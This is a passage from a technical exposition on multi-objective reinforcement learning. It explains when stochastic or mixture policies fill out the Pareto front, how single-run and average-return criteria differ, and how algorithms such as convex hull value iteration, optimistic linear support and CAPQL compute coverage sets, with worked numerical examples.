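| $a_0$ | $a_0$ | (6.5, 8) | $w$ from 1/6 to 1/2 |
| $a_1$ | $a_1$ | (10, 2.5) | no $w$ |
| $a_1$ | $a_0$ | (12.5, 2) | $w$ from 1/2 |

The second score falls whenever the first rises, so all four are on the front of deterministic stationary policies. But (10, 2.5) is unsupported because its weighted sum is always at least 1 below the best.

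Now let the agent choose at random in $s_0$, taking $a_0$ with probability 0.4, and always take $a_0$ in $s_1$. Its average reward in $s_0$ is $0.4\,(1, 5) + 0.6\,(5, 1) = (3.4, 2.6)$, and its value vector is

$$1.5\,(3.4,\; 2.6) + 0.5\,(10,\; 1) = (10.1,\; 4.4).$$

This beats (10, 2.5) on both objectives. As the two probabilities vary from 0 to 1, the expected returns fill a parallelogram whose corners are the four deterministic policies. The Pareto front is now its two upper edges, which run from (4, 8.5) to (6.5, 8) and then to (12.5, 2). The policy that scores (10, 2.5) is at the lower corner and would be optimal only under negative weights.

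### Averaging the time spent on each action

The example is unusually simple because the actions do not affect which state comes next. When they do, averaging the action probabilities of two policies does not always average their scores. Suppose there is a single state with two actions. Stopping earns 1 and ends the process, while waiting earns 0 and leaves the agent in the same state. With a discount factor of 0.5, always stopping scores 1 and always waiting scores 0, so the average of their scores is 1/2. Stopping with probability 1/2 at each step scores 2/3.

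What one should average is the discounted time that a policy spends on each action in each state. Write $x(s,a)$ for this state-action frequency:

$$x(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\; a_t = a).$$

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, sets out three facts about these numbers. A policy's value vector is a linear function of them, because it is the sum of the reward vectors, each multiplied by its frequency:

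$$\mathbf{V}^\pi = \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,\mathbf{r}(s,a).$$

They also obey a conservation rule. The time spent in a state must equal its starting probability plus the discounted flow into it from all states:

$$\sum_a x(s',a) = \mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, x(s,a).$$

Finally, any non-negative numbers that satisfy this rule belong to some stationary policy. To recover the policy, divide the frequency of each action by the total for its state:

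$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_b x(s,b)}.$$

(If the total is zero, the agent never visits the state and can do anything there.)

Convexity follows because the conservation rule is linear. The averages of two policies' frequencies also satisfy the rule, so they belong to a stationary policy whose value vector is the average of the original two. In the stopping example, always stopping has a frequency of 1 for stopping and 0 for waiting, and always waiting has frequencies of 0 and 2. The averages are 0.5 and 1, so the matching policy stops with probability $0.5/1.5 = 1/3$ and scores exactly 1/2.

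With finitely many states and actions, the possible frequencies form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners, and the corners correspond to deterministic stationary policies. The value vectors are a linear function of the frequencies, so they also form a polytope. Grand-Clément shows that policies that depend on the whole past reach exactly the same value vectors as stationary stochastic policies.

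### What the propositions claim

Lu and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, an infinite horizon and a discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. All objectives share one set of transition probabilities, and the policies are stationary but may be stochastic. Under these assumptions, they state in Proposition 3 that the achievable value vectors form a convex set for any single starting state and any distribution of starting states.

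Proposition 4 connects this set to weighted sums. It states the familiar result that a policy which is best under strictly positive weights is Pareto optimal. It also states that every Pareto optimal policy is best under some choice of weights, where some but not all of the weights may be zero.

The zero weights are unnecessary. The value vectors form a polytope, a shape with flat sides, and Che and colleagues and Grand-Clément both prove that strictly positive weights reach every Pareto optimal point of such a shape. So for stochastic policies in a finite process, the convex hull and the Pareto front are the same set.

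Lu and colleagues present their result as a correction to a view that they say researchers had held for more than a decade: that the set of value vectors is irregular in shape, so weighted sums cannot find all Pareto optimal policies. They cite *On the Limitations of Scalarisation for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning of Pareto Fronts* (Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues, 2008), among other works, for this view. The limitation is real for deterministic policies, as the policy scoring (10, 2.5) shows, but Lu and colleagues' result concerns a different set of policies, so both claims are true.

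The convexity was not entirely new either. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that it also follows from work on constrained decision processes going back to 1983, which uses the frequencies above. They add that Feinberg and Shwartz showed in 1995 that the value vectors are convex when policies can vary over time, and that Vamplew and co-authors had similar results for mixture policies. Their own proof instead shows that if no weighting makes a policy best, small changes to its action probabilities can move its value vector in any direction, so a series of such changes can follow the whole straight line between two value vectors.

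### Edges that weighted sums cannot single out

Every point on the two upper edges of the parallelogram is optimal for some weight $w$, but only two values of $w$ make more than a single corner optimal. At $w = 1/6$, every point on the edge from (4, 8.5) to (6.5, 8) has the same weighted sum, 7.75. At $w = 1/2$, every point on the edge from (6.5, 8) to (12.5, 2) has the sum 7.25. A designer who draws $w$ at random will almost surely miss both values, and even at those values, rounding errors would move the solution to a corner.

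Suppose two stakeholders want a policy that gives them equal scores. On the long edge this is (7.25, 7.25), which the agent reaches by taking $a_0$ with probability 7/8 in $s_0$ and always taking it in $s_1$. Equal weights make this policy best but don't single it out, because they make (12.5, 2) equally good. An algorithm that returns any best policy could return either, and many algorithms prefer deterministic policies. Maximizing the lower of the two scores instead gives (7.25, 7.25) as the only solution.

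Lu and colleagues add a bonus for random choice to the rewards, which bends the flat edges into a curve so that each weighting has one solution (the next section discusses their algorithm, CAPQL). If the corners and the target are already known, it is simpler to choose randomly between the corner policies. For example, choosing the policy that scores (6.5, 8) with probability 0.4 and the one that scores (12.5, 2) with probability 0.6 gives an expected score of (10.1, 4.4).

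### The front can depend on the starting state

If the same process starts in $s_1$ instead, the value vector is 0.5 times the average reward in $s_0$ plus 1.5 times that in $s_1$. The policy that always takes $a_1$ then scores (10, 3.5), and the one that always takes $a_0$ scores (15.5, 4). So the unsupported policy is dominated even among deterministic policies, although it was not when the agent started in $s_0$. Roijers and colleagues warn that whether a policy belongs to a coverage set can depend on the starting state, and a designer who tests policies from only one state can miss this.

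Stochastic policies remove the problem in many cases. Lu and colleagues prove that if the process is ergodic (roughly, it keeps returning to every state), a policy that is Pareto optimal from one starting state is Pareto optimal from all of them. In the example, the same policies produce the two upper edges whichever state the process starts in.

Comparing policies state by state can give a different Pareto set from comparing them from one start or an average over starts. The policy that chooses each action with probability 1/2 scores (8.25, 5.25) from $s_0$ and (12.75, 3.75) from $s_1$. Raising the probability of $a_0$ to 0.6 in $s_0$ and 0.9 in $s_1$ improves the scores from $s_0$ to (8.65, 5.65), but lowers the second score from $s_1$ to 3.35. No change to the two probabilities improves both scores from both states, so this policy counts as Pareto optimal if a rival must be at least as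 good from every state, even though it lies in the middle of the parallelogram. Lu and colleagues show that this discrepancy vanishes as the discount factor approaches 1.

### Which set a designer needs

Roijers and colleagues classify problems by how people will judge the value vector and by which policies are allowed. They call a utility function increasing if it never falls when a score rises. Such a function can be a weighted sum, the lowest score or a product of the scores.

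| Utility | Policies allowed | If the utility is known | If it is still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Deterministic or stochastic | One deterministic stationary policy | Convex coverage set of deterministic stationary policies |
| Any increasing function | Deterministic only | One deterministic policy, perhaps varying over time | Pareto coverage set, including policies that vary over time |
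| Any increasing function | Stochastic too | One mixture of deterministic stationary policies | Convex coverage set of deterministic stationary policies, from which to build mixtures |

The top row relies on the standard theorem that a decision process with a single reward always has a best policy that is both deterministic and stationary. Fixing $\mathbf{w}$ turns the multi-objective process into one with a single reward, so such a policy exists for every weighting, and random choice and memory cannot raise the best weighted sum. A set that contains one such policy for each weighting is therefore complete.

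The result in the bottom row holds because, for any policy off the hull, some lottery over a convex coverage set dominates it. Roijers and colleagues conclude that a designer can store a few deterministic policies and construct a Pareto coverage set from them when needed. As with the coin bets, a lottery over good policies can still be dominated, so a mixture should combine only neighbouring policies on the front.

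Only one of the three rows, increasing utility with deterministic policies, therefore requires a Pareto coverage set. Roijers and colleagues call this surprising, since the Pareto front is the most common solution concept in the field, and say they know of no earlier work that makes it explicit. That row still covers important problems. Roijers and colleagues note that choosing at random may be inappropriate in medical treatment, and Grand-Clément notes that a random policy can be hard to explain to practitioners.

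### Taking turns instead of tossing a coin

The middle row mentions policies that vary over time because of a theorem that D. J. White published in 1982. A deterministic policy that changes its action with time can dominate a stationary one that no other deterministic stationary policy dominates. Roijers and colleagues adapt his example, which has one state and three actions with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With a discount factor of 0.9, repeating one action forever scores (30, 0), (0, 30) or (10, 10), and all three are Pareto optimal among deterministic stationary policies. Alternating between the first two actions gives

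$$\left(\frac{3}{1-\gamma^2},\; \frac{3\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\right) \approx (15.8,\; 14.2),$$

which is better on both objectives than (10, 10). The alternating policy dominates whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.5.

Its two scores add up to 30, so its value vector lies on the line segment between (30, 0) and (0, 30), as do the mixtures of those two policies. If $\gamma$ is at least 0.5, suitable sequences of the first two actions can reach every point on this segment. The remaining steps together always carry at least as much weight as the current one, so later choices can correct any imbalance. The agent in this example can therefore close the gap without randomness.

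Finding such policies is harder than finding stationary ones. Standard methods compute the value of each state and choose the best action there. For a policy that changes with time, they must compute a separate value for each state at each time step. Roijers and colleagues point out that finite-horizon planners already keep such a table, but that this is impossible with an infinite horizon because the table would be infinite.

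### One run or the average of many

Everything so far applies utility to the value vector, which is an average over many runs. Someone who will follow a policy only once may care about the utility of the outcome she actually gets. If $\mathbf{Z}^\pi$ is the return from a single run, the two criteria are

$$u\!\left(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{Z}^\pi]\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\!\left[u(\mathbf{Z}^\pi)\right].$$

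They agree for weighted sums, which can move inside the average. For other utilities they can rank policies in opposite orders.

Röpke, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making*, describe a patient who wants a treatment to be both effective and comfortable, and whose utility is the product of the two scores. Treatment A gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability. Treatment B always gives (0.45, 0.45). On average A scores (0.5, 0.5), which dominates B and has a product of 0.25 against 0.2025. But both possible outcomes of A have a product of 0, so the expected utility is 0 for A and 0.2025 for B. The patient would therefore want B, which the Pareto front leaves out.

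The same problem affects mixture policies. In White's example, suppose that utility is the lower of the two scores. A policy that picks one of the first two actions with equal probability at the start, then repeats it, has the value vector (15, 15), but each run ends with (30, 0) or (0, 30) and a utility of 0. Always taking the third action guarantees 10, and alternating between the first two guarantees about 14.2. So the claim that a convex coverage set is enough when stochastic policies are allowed holds only for people who judge a policy by its average returns.

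Memory can also matter for single runs. Roijers and colleagues describe an agent that has collected either (5, 0) or (3, 3) and can now add (4, 4) or (0, 5). Utility is again the lower total. If both histories are equally likely, an agent that remembers which one occurred can finish with (5, 5) or (7, 7), for an expected utility of 6. Without memory, its best option is always to add (4, 4), for an expected utility of 5.5. The advantage disappears if utility applies to the average totals, because tossing a coin between the two actions gives an average of (6, 6), and no policy with memory can raise the lower average above 6.

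A further mistake is to apply the utility to each step's reward and add up the results. Roijers and colleagues illustrate it with a form of Chebyshev scalarization, which scores a vector by its shortfall from an ideal point $\mathbf{p}$:

$$f(\mathbf{V}) = -\max_i w_i\,|p_i - V_i| \;-\; \epsilon \sum_i w_i\,|p_i - V_i|.$$

The ideal point is (3, 3), both weights are 0.5 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01. An agent earns (0, 3) and then (3, 0), without discounting. Its total is (3, 3), which scores 0 because it equals the ideal point. Scored separately, each reward falls short by 3 on one objective and gets $-1.5 - 0.015 = -1.515$, so the sum is −3.03. Nothing is random, so the average return and the return from a single run both score 0. A standard algorithm would instead use −3.03 if a programmer replaced each reward vector with its Chebyshev score.

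### Comparing whole distributions

Röpke and colleagues compare the full distributions of returns to serve people who judge single runs. For any vector $\mathbf{v}$, let $F_\pi(\mathbf{v})$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ earns no more than $\mathbf{v}$ on every objective. A policy distributionally dominates another if its $F$ is never higher than the other's and its marginal distribution is strictly better on at least one objective. The distributional undominated set contains every policy that no other policy distributionally dominates.

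This kind of dominance implies Pareto dominance of the averages, so the new set always contains the Pareto front. It also keeps treatment B, because A has a 50 per cent chance of zero effectiveness and B has no such chance. A smaller, convex version removes policies that a mixture of distributions dominates. It still contains the convex hull, but in general neither it nor the Pareto front contains the other.

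The guarantee behind these sets is narrower than the treatment example suggests. For two objectives, Röpke and colleagues prove that a dominating policy has higher expected utility if

$$\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial v_1\, \partial v_2} \leq 0,$$

which means that a gain on one objective is worth no more when the other is high. The patient's product has a cross-derivative of 1, so the theorem does not cover her. Suppose one treatment gives (2.1, 1) or (1, 2.1) with equal chances, and another gives (2, 2) or (1, 1). The first distributionally dominates the second, but its expected product is 2.1 against 2.5. The set would discard the treatment she prefers.

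The distributional undominated set can be very large, however. Röpke and colleagues generated five random processes in each of three sizes. The set had 13 policies on average for processes with 5 states, 2 actions and at most 3 steps, and 639 for those with 15 states, 4 actions and at most 7 steps. In the larger processes, on average, only 3.4 per cent of these policies were on the Pareto front and 1.3 per cent on the convex hull, while the convex version of the set kept 53 per cent. These counts are approximate because the algorithm rounded the distributions and merged similar ones to limit its memory use. They still suggest that a designer who plans for single runs without knowing the utility will have far more candidate policies to present.

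### When each objective has its own model

Stakeholders can disagree about what an action will do as well as about what its results are worth. Grand-Clément studies this case by giving each objective its own transition probabilities and rewards. The averaging argument above then fails because a policy has different state-action frequencies in each model.

In his example, the agent starts in a state that it can leave only with the right action, and the discount factor is 0.5. According to the first model, $a_1$ leaves the state with a return of 1 and $a_2$ changes nothing. According to the second, $a_2$ leaves with a return of 4 and $a_1$ changes nothing. A stationary policy that takes $a_1$ with probability $q$ has the value vector

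$$\left(\frac{2q}{1+q},\; \frac{8(1-q)}{2-q}\right).$$

Always taking $a_1$ gives (1, 0), and always taking $a_2$ gives (0, 4). An even lottery over these two policies gives (0.5, 2). A stationary policy needs $q = 1/3$ to match the lottery's first score, but $q = 2/3$ to match its second. No stationary policy matches both, and the stationary value vectors form a curve instead of a convex set.

Changing the action over time helps much more. Taking $a_2$ first and then $a_1$ gives (0.5, 4), since the agent leaves immediately under the second model and one step late under the first. The opposite order gives (1, 2). The Pareto front of all policies is the line between these two points, and every stationary policy, deterministic or stochastic, is worse than some point on that line. The table of policy types does not apply here, because a convex coverage set of deterministic stationary policies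 would contain only (1, 0) and (0, 4).

Grand-Clément proves that the value vectors form a convex set if policies can depend on the whole past. Such a policy can have the same effect as choosing one of two other policies at random at the start and following it throughout. At each step, it mixes their action probabilities, giving more weight to the policy that was more likely to produce the actions taken so far. The transition probabilities cancel out of this calculation, so the same policy has this effect in every model.

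In principle, every Pareto optimal policy therefore still maximizes some weighted sum, although some weights may have to be zero. When the transitions are shared, a programmer can combine the rewards and run a standard algorithm, but when they differ, there is no single decision process to run it on. Grand-Clément reports that maximizing even an equally weighted sum of the returns from two models is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

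Maximizing the lower of the two scores is also NP-hard, and the tied solutions can include dominated policies. In the example, the highest possible minimum is 1, which is achieved by both the policy scoring (1, 2) and a dominated policy scoring (1, 1). Grand-Clément proves that at least one solution is always Pareto optimal, and choosing the solution with the largest total score finds one.

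## Algorithms that compute the convex coverage set

If people judge policies by a weighted sum, or accept mixture policies and judge them by average returns, a designer needs only one best deterministic stationary policy for each weighting. In principle, she could find these by listing every deterministic stationary policy and testing each one with the linear program for E-admissibility. But a process with 20 states and 4 actions has $4^{20}$ such policies, about a trillion, so practical algorithms must find the useful ones without listing the rest.

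### Value iteration with sets of vectors

Ordinary value iteration, a standard method for a single reward, stores one number for each action in each state. The number estimates the return from taking that action and acting as well as possible afterwards. The algorithm repeatedly recalculates each number as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, averaged over the possible next states.

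Barrett and Narayanan (2008), in *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria*, store a set of vectors in place of each number. Their convex hull value iteration updates the set for action $a$ in state $s$ as follows:

1. For each possible next state, pool the vectors of all its actions and discard those that no weighting makes best.
2. Multiply each next state's vectors by the probability of reaching it, and form every sum that takes one vector from each next state.
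3. Multiply the sums by the discount factor, add the reward vector $\mathbf{r}(s,a)$, and discard again.

The two-state example from the previous section illustrates the update. In $s_0$ the rewards are (1, 5) for $a_0$ and (5, 1) for $a_1$. In $s_1$ they are (10, 1) and (5, 2). Both states are equally likely at the next step, and the discount factor is 0.5. If every set starts with just (0, 0), then after one round each action's set contains only that action's reward.

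In the second round, the algorithm averages each vector from $s_0$ with each vector from $s_1$, which gives (5.5, 3), (3, 3.5), (7.5, 1) and (5, 1.5). It discards (5, 1.5) because (5.5, 3) dominates it. It then halves the other three and adds (1, 5) to each, which gives (3.75, 6.5), (2.5, 6.75) and (4.75, 5.5) as the new set for $a_0$ in $s_0$. Action $a_1$ contributes three more vectors for $s_0$. Of these six, (2.5, 6.75), (3.75, 6.5) and (8.75, 1.5) are enough to provide a best vector for every weighting.

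Each later round keeps three vectors for $s_0$ and halves each vector's distance to its limit. The limits are (4, 8.5), (6.5, 8) and (12.5, 2), the value vectors of the three deterministic policies that are each optimal for some weighting. Without the discarding steps, the pool would have 8 vectors after two rounds, 128 after three and 32,768 after four, counting repeats.

Barrett and Narayanan define the convex hull geometrically, so the basic version of their algorithm also keeps vectors that are optimal only for negative weights. If the weights must be positive, they suggest computing only the part of the hull that is optimal for such weights, which also saves time.

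### Why it is safe to discard vectors early

A vector that looks useless now might become useful after the algorithm adds other rewards to it. For weighted sums this cannot happen. Suppose the next state is $s_1$ with probability $p_1$ and $s_2$ with probability $p_2$, and the two states offer the sets $A$ and $B$. For any weighting $\mathbf{w}$,

$$\max_{\mathbf{q}\in A,\,\mathbf{u}\in B} \mathbf{w}\cdot(p_1\mathbf{q} + p_2\mathbf{u}) = p_1 \max_{\mathbf{q}\in A} \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{q} \;+\; p_2 \max_{\mathbf{u}\in B} \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{u}.$$

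The best sum at $\mathbf{w}$ is therefore a sum of vectors that are each best in their own set at $\mathbf{w}$. Discounting every vector in a set and adding the same reward to each does not change which one is best. So a vector that is not best in its set under any weighting is never needed later.

Barrett and Narayanan use this to prove that their algorithm is correct. For any weights, the highest weighted sum in each set in every round equals the value that ordinary value iteration would have reached with those weights. The algorithm therefore converges for all weights, as fast as value iteration does for each choice of them.

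The proof assumes that the utility is linear. If it is nonlinear, the discarded vectors can include good compromises, such as option 5 among the coin bets.

Barrett and Narayanan ran the algorithm on an example with three objectives. An agent on a grid collects two resources and faces a 10 per cent chance of attack whenever it enters one of two enemy squares. The algorithm finds six policies, which differ in which resources the agent fetches and which enemies it avoids. Barrett and Narayanan point out that the stored sets could also be used to infer an observed agent's weights. If the agent acts optimally for some weighting, each of its choices rules out some weights, leaving the range it might have.

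Combining the sets takes the most computation. With $n$ vectors per set and $d$ objectives, Barrett and Narayanan estimate that a simple implementation multiplies the work of ordinary value iteration by a factor of up to order $n^{2\lfloor d/2 \rfloor}$. In the worst case, $n$ is very large because every deterministic stationary policy is best under some weighting.

Discarding vectors this way also takes more computation than deleting dominated ones, but it leaves smaller sets for the next step. Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek (2013) studied this trade-off for teams of cooperating agents in *Computing Convex Coverage Sets for Multi-Objective Coordination Graphs*. They found that computing the convex coverage set takes more computation than computing the Pareto coverage set in unstructured problems, but less in many problems where each agent interacts with only a few others.

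### Solving one weighting at a time

Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek then moved the multiple objectives out of the inner calculation in *Linear Support for Multi-Objective Coordination Graphs* (2014). Their algorithm, optimistic linear support, chooses a weighting, passes the resulting single-objective problem to an ordinary solver, and stores the value vector of the policy the solver returns. It then uses the stored vectors to choose the next weighting.

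With two objectives, each policy's weighted sum is a straight line when plotted against the first weight $w$. The highest weighted sum among the stored policies, plotted the same way, bends wherever the best policy changes. The algorithm tries the two extreme weights first, then the weights at the bends, which Roijers and colleagues call corner weights.

On the two-state example it runs as follows:

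| First weight $w$ | Reason for trying it | Best stored sum beforehand | Sum from the solver | New value vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | extreme weight | none | 8.5 | (4, 8.5) |
| 1 | extreme weight | 4 | 12.5 | (12.5, 2) |
| 13/30 | the first two lines cross | 6.55 | 7.35 | (6.5, 8) |
| 1/2 | (6.5, 8) and (12.5, 2) tie | 7.25 | 7.25 | none |
| 1/6 | (4, 8.5) and (6.5, 8) tie | 7.75 | 7.75 | none |

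The lines for the two stored policies cross where $8.5 - 4.5w = 2 + 10.5w$, at $w = 13/30$. At this weight, the solver finds a policy that scores 0.8 more than either stored one. The new policy's line crosses the old ones at $w = 1/2$ and $w = 1/6$. Solving at these weights brings no improvement, so the algorithm stops. It finds three policies in five single-objective solves and never evaluates the unsupported policy that scores (10, 2.5).

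(An implementation needs some care with ties. At $w = 0$ a solver could return a dominated policy that ties on the second objective. At $w = 1/2$ it could return a stochastic policy on the edge between the two stored ones, which has a new value vector but does not improve the best sum.)

### Why the algorithm can stop, and how far off it can be

Checking only the corner and extreme weights is enough because of a theorem that Roijers and colleagues take from H.-T. Cheng's 1988 thesis on planning with incomplete information. Let $V^*(w)$ be the highest weighted sum that any policy achieves at $w$, and $V_S(w)$ the highest among the stored policies. Between two neighbouring corner weights, $V_S$ is a straight line. $V^*$ is convex because it is the maximum of many straight lines. The shortfall $V^* - V_S$ is therefore convex on that interval, so it is highest at one of the ends. If the shortfall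 is zero at all the corner and extreme weights, it is zero everywhere.

A designer who cannot wait for the algorithm to finish can still bound the error. After the first two solves, she knows that no policy scores above 12.5 on the first objective or above 8.5 on the second. At $w = 13/30$, no policy can therefore score more than

$$\tfrac{13}{30}\times 12.5 + \tfrac{17}{30}\times 8.5 \approx 10.23.$$

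The stored policies score 6.55 there, so a new policy could add at most 3.68, or 36 per cent of the optimistic figure. After the third solve, a small linear program gives maximum gains of 0.71 (8.9 per cent) at $w = 1/2$ and 0.31 (3.8 per cent) at $w = 1/6$. The algorithm tries the weight with the largest possible percentage gain first, so it tries 1/2 before 1/6.

Roijers and colleagues prove that the largest percentage still in the queue limits the relative shortfall at every weighting. In the example, a designer who tolerates a 10 per cent error could stop after three solves. She would already have the complete set, but she would know only that it was within 8.9 per cent of the best. (Percentages make sense only if the totals are positive. For costs such as minutes and euros, she could use the absolute gains instead.)

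Tolerating small errors can save a lot of time. Roijers and colleagues generated random two-objective problems in which 110 agents each choose an action once. The exact algorithm took 71 seconds on average. A tolerance of 1 per cent reduced the time to 1.3 seconds and the number of options returned from 44.5 to about 5.5.

Each solve either finds a new policy or confirms a corner weight, so for two objectives the number of solves is at most about twice the number of policies in the final set. For three objectives, there are about two corner weights per policy. With more than three, the number of corner weights can grow exponentially with the number of objectives, and the method loses its advantage over methods that prune sets internally.

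Roijers and colleagues also warn that the theorem requires an exact solver. A weaker guarantee holds if the solver's error is known. If every solve comes within $\delta$ of the best sum, the shortfall is at most $\delta$ at each corner weight and, by the same convexity argument, at all other weightings. However, $\delta$ is usually unknown for a neural network trained by trial and error.

Because each weighting is solved separately, an improvement to the single-objective solver speeds up the whole method. The solution for one weighting can also be the starting point for another. In *Point-Based Planning for Multi-Objective POMDPs*, Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek reuse earlier solutions this way for agents that cannot fully observe their state, and still obtain a bounded approximation for every weighting.

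### Moving between neighbouring corners

A further saving comes from the shape of the set of achievable value vectors. When stochastic policies are allowed, this set is a polytope whose corners belong to deterministic policies. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, prove that the policies at two neighbouring corners almost always differ in only one state. ("Almost always" means that exceptions require special coincidences among the rewards and transition probabilities.) Their algorithm needs a single-objective solver only once, for any positive weighting, and then moves along the edges of the front:

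1. Take a corner policy and calculate the value vector of every deterministic policy that differs from it in one state. Remove dominated ones.
2. Compute the geometric convex hull of the remaining vectors and the current one, and find the faces that meet at the current corner.
3. Keep the faces that some strictly positive weighting makes best. Add their other corners to the list of policies to explore.

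In the two-state example, suppose the first solve returns the policy that always takes $a_0$, with scores (6.5, 8). Changing its action in $s_0$ gives (12.5, 2), and changing its action in $s_1$ gives (4, 8.5). Each of these points is joined to (6.5, 8) by an edge that is optimal for some positive weights. The only other neighbour of (4, 8.5) is (10, 2.5). The algorithm rejects the segment between these two points because it lies below (6.5, 8) and would be optimal only for negative weights. It rejects the segment from (12.5, 2) to (10, 2.5) for the same reason and stops with three corners and two edges.

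The search saves no work in this small example because it evaluates all four policies. With 5 states and 5 actions there are 3,125 deterministic policies, but each has only 20 neighbours. Evaluating a given policy is also easier than finding the best one. Li and colleagues' search runs one round of these steps for each corner on the front, so it still takes a long time if there are very many corners.

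Li and colleagues assume discounted rewards and a positive chance of starting in every state. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, prove similar results for long-run average costs, which suit systems that run indefinitely. They assume that under every stationary policy, the process eventually settles into a single group of states that it keeps revisiting.

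Luo and Pappas describe the Pareto front as a continuous surface made of flat pieces. It has none of the dents described earlier because they allow stochastic policies, which dominate the unsupported deterministic ones. The front is the part of the polytope's boundary that positive weights select. Its corners form a convex coverage set, and its edges and faces contain the stochastic policies in between.

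A policy on an edge needs to choose at random in only one state, the one where the two corner policies differ. Suppose a designer wants costs that are a fraction $b$ of the first policy's and $1-b$ of the second's. Luo and Pappas show that the agent should take the first policy's action in that state with probability

$$\alpha = \frac{b\,\nu_1}{b\,\nu_1 + (1-b)\,\nu_2},$$

where $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ are the fractions of time that the two policies spend there. For example, if they spend 40 and 20 per cent of their time in the state, a midpoint between their costs requires $\alpha = 2/3$, not 1/2.

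Luo and Pappas apply the results to a sensor that must balance the accuracy of a remote estimate against how often it transmits. Under every corner policy, the sensor transmits once the time since its last successful update reaches a threshold. Neighbouring corners have neighbouring thresholds, so one can trace the entire front without solving any decision problem. In one version, the same corner was optimal for every cost per transmission between 108.7 and 178.1, so any weight in that range would have returned the same policy. Most problems lack this structure, and the paper does not test a general search algorithm.

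### Networks that take the weights as an input

The methods described so far assume a model of the process, or at least a reliable solver. In large problems, a learning program has to estimate values from experience instead. Training a separate network for each weighting wastes experience, because what the program learns about one weighting is often useful for others. Many methods therefore train a single network that receives the weights along with the state.

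Yang and co-authors introduced envelope Q-learning, a prominent example, in 2019. As Park and Sung (2025), in *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe it, the network estimates a vector $\mathbf{Q}(s, a, \mathbf{w})$, the expected returns on all objectives if the agent takes action $a$ and then follows the best policy for $\mathbf{w}$. The distinctive part is the training target. A simpler method would look up the next state's vectors for the current weights only. Envelope Q-learning also searches the vectors that the network has learned for other weights:

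$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{r} + \gamma\,\mathbf{Q}(s', a^*, \mathbf{w}^*), \qquad (a^*, \mathbf{w}^*) = \arg\max_{a',\,\mathbf{w}'}\; \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}(s', a', \mathbf{w}').$$

Suppose the next state is $s_0$ in the two-state example. The network has already learned (6.5, 8) for $w = 0.4$, but its best estimate for $w = 0.2$ is still (4, 8.5). At $w = 0.2$, the weighted sums of these vectors are 7.7 and 7.6, so the target uses the vector learned for $w = 0.4$. The search serves the same purpose as the pooled sets in convex hull value iteration, except that a network approximates the sets.

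Generalized policy improvement, which Alegre and co-authors combine with optimistic linear support, also shares knowledge between weightings, but it does so when the agent acts. Given stored policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$ and new weights $\mathbf{w}$, the agent chooses

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i\; \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}^{\pi_i}(s, a).$$

With exact values, the combined policy is at least as good as every stored policy at $\mathbf{w}$, and it can be better than all of them. In the two-state example, if the agent has stored only the policies that score (4, 8.5) and (12.5, 2), then at $w = 13/30$ the rule picks $a_0$ in both states. The weighted reward of $a_0$ is 3.27 in $s_0$, against 2.73 for the other action, and 4.9 in $s_1$, against 3.3. This gives the missing policy, which scores (6.5, 8), without new training. One step is enough here because actions do not affect the next state.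 In general, the combined policy may not be optimal until the stored policies form a convex coverage set.

The GPI-LS variant uses this rule to choose which corner weight to train on next. *Linear Support*, a documentation page for a public software library, describes both GPI-LS and the original algorithm, and programmers can switch between them.

### A bonus that removes the jumps

Flat fronts cause difficulty for networks conditioned on weights. In the two-state example, the best value vector jumps from (6.5, 8) to (12.5, 2) as $w$ rises past 1/2. A typical network's output changes smoothly with its input, so this jump is hard to reproduce. Lu and colleagues attribute unstable training in earlier methods, including envelope Q-learning, to such jumps.

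Their algorithm, CAPQL (concave-augmented Pareto Q-learning), adds the same bonus for randomness to every objective:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{r}}(s, a) = \mathbf{r}(s, a) + \alpha\, H(\pi(\cdot \mid s))\,\mathbf{1}.$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the policy's choice in state $s$. It is zero if the policy always takes the same action, and highest if all actions are equally likely. Entropy is strongly concave, so the bonus curves the flat edges of the front. Lu and colleagues prove that, with the bonus, the single best value vector for each positive weighting changes continuously with the weights, and that every point on the modified front is best for some weighting.

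In the two-state example, the best policy with the bonus takes $a_0$ in $s_0$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(4-8w)/\alpha}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, this is about 0.69 at $w = 0.45$, 0.5 at $w = 0.5$ and 0.31 at $w = 0.55$. Without the bonus, it would drop from 1 to 0 at $w = 0.5$. Two stakeholders who want equal scores can now each get about 7.18 at a weight of about 0.387, which is about 0.07 less than the 7.25 each could get in the original problem. A smaller $\alpha$ reduces this loss but makes the best policy more sensitive to the weights, which brings back the training problem.

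CAPQL produces stochastic policies, so it suits people who accept random choices and care about average returns. Unlike optimistic linear support, it provides no comparable error bound, so a designer cannot tell from the trained network how far it falls short at weights she has not tested.

Researchers have not agreed that a single network is the best design. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) uses one network, while *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution* (2026) proposes a small ensemble of policies. The ensemble paper measures success over a chosen distribution of weights. This standard is weaker than the one a convex coverage set must meet, because a policy can do well on average and still fail at rare weightings.

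### Reducing many objectives to a few

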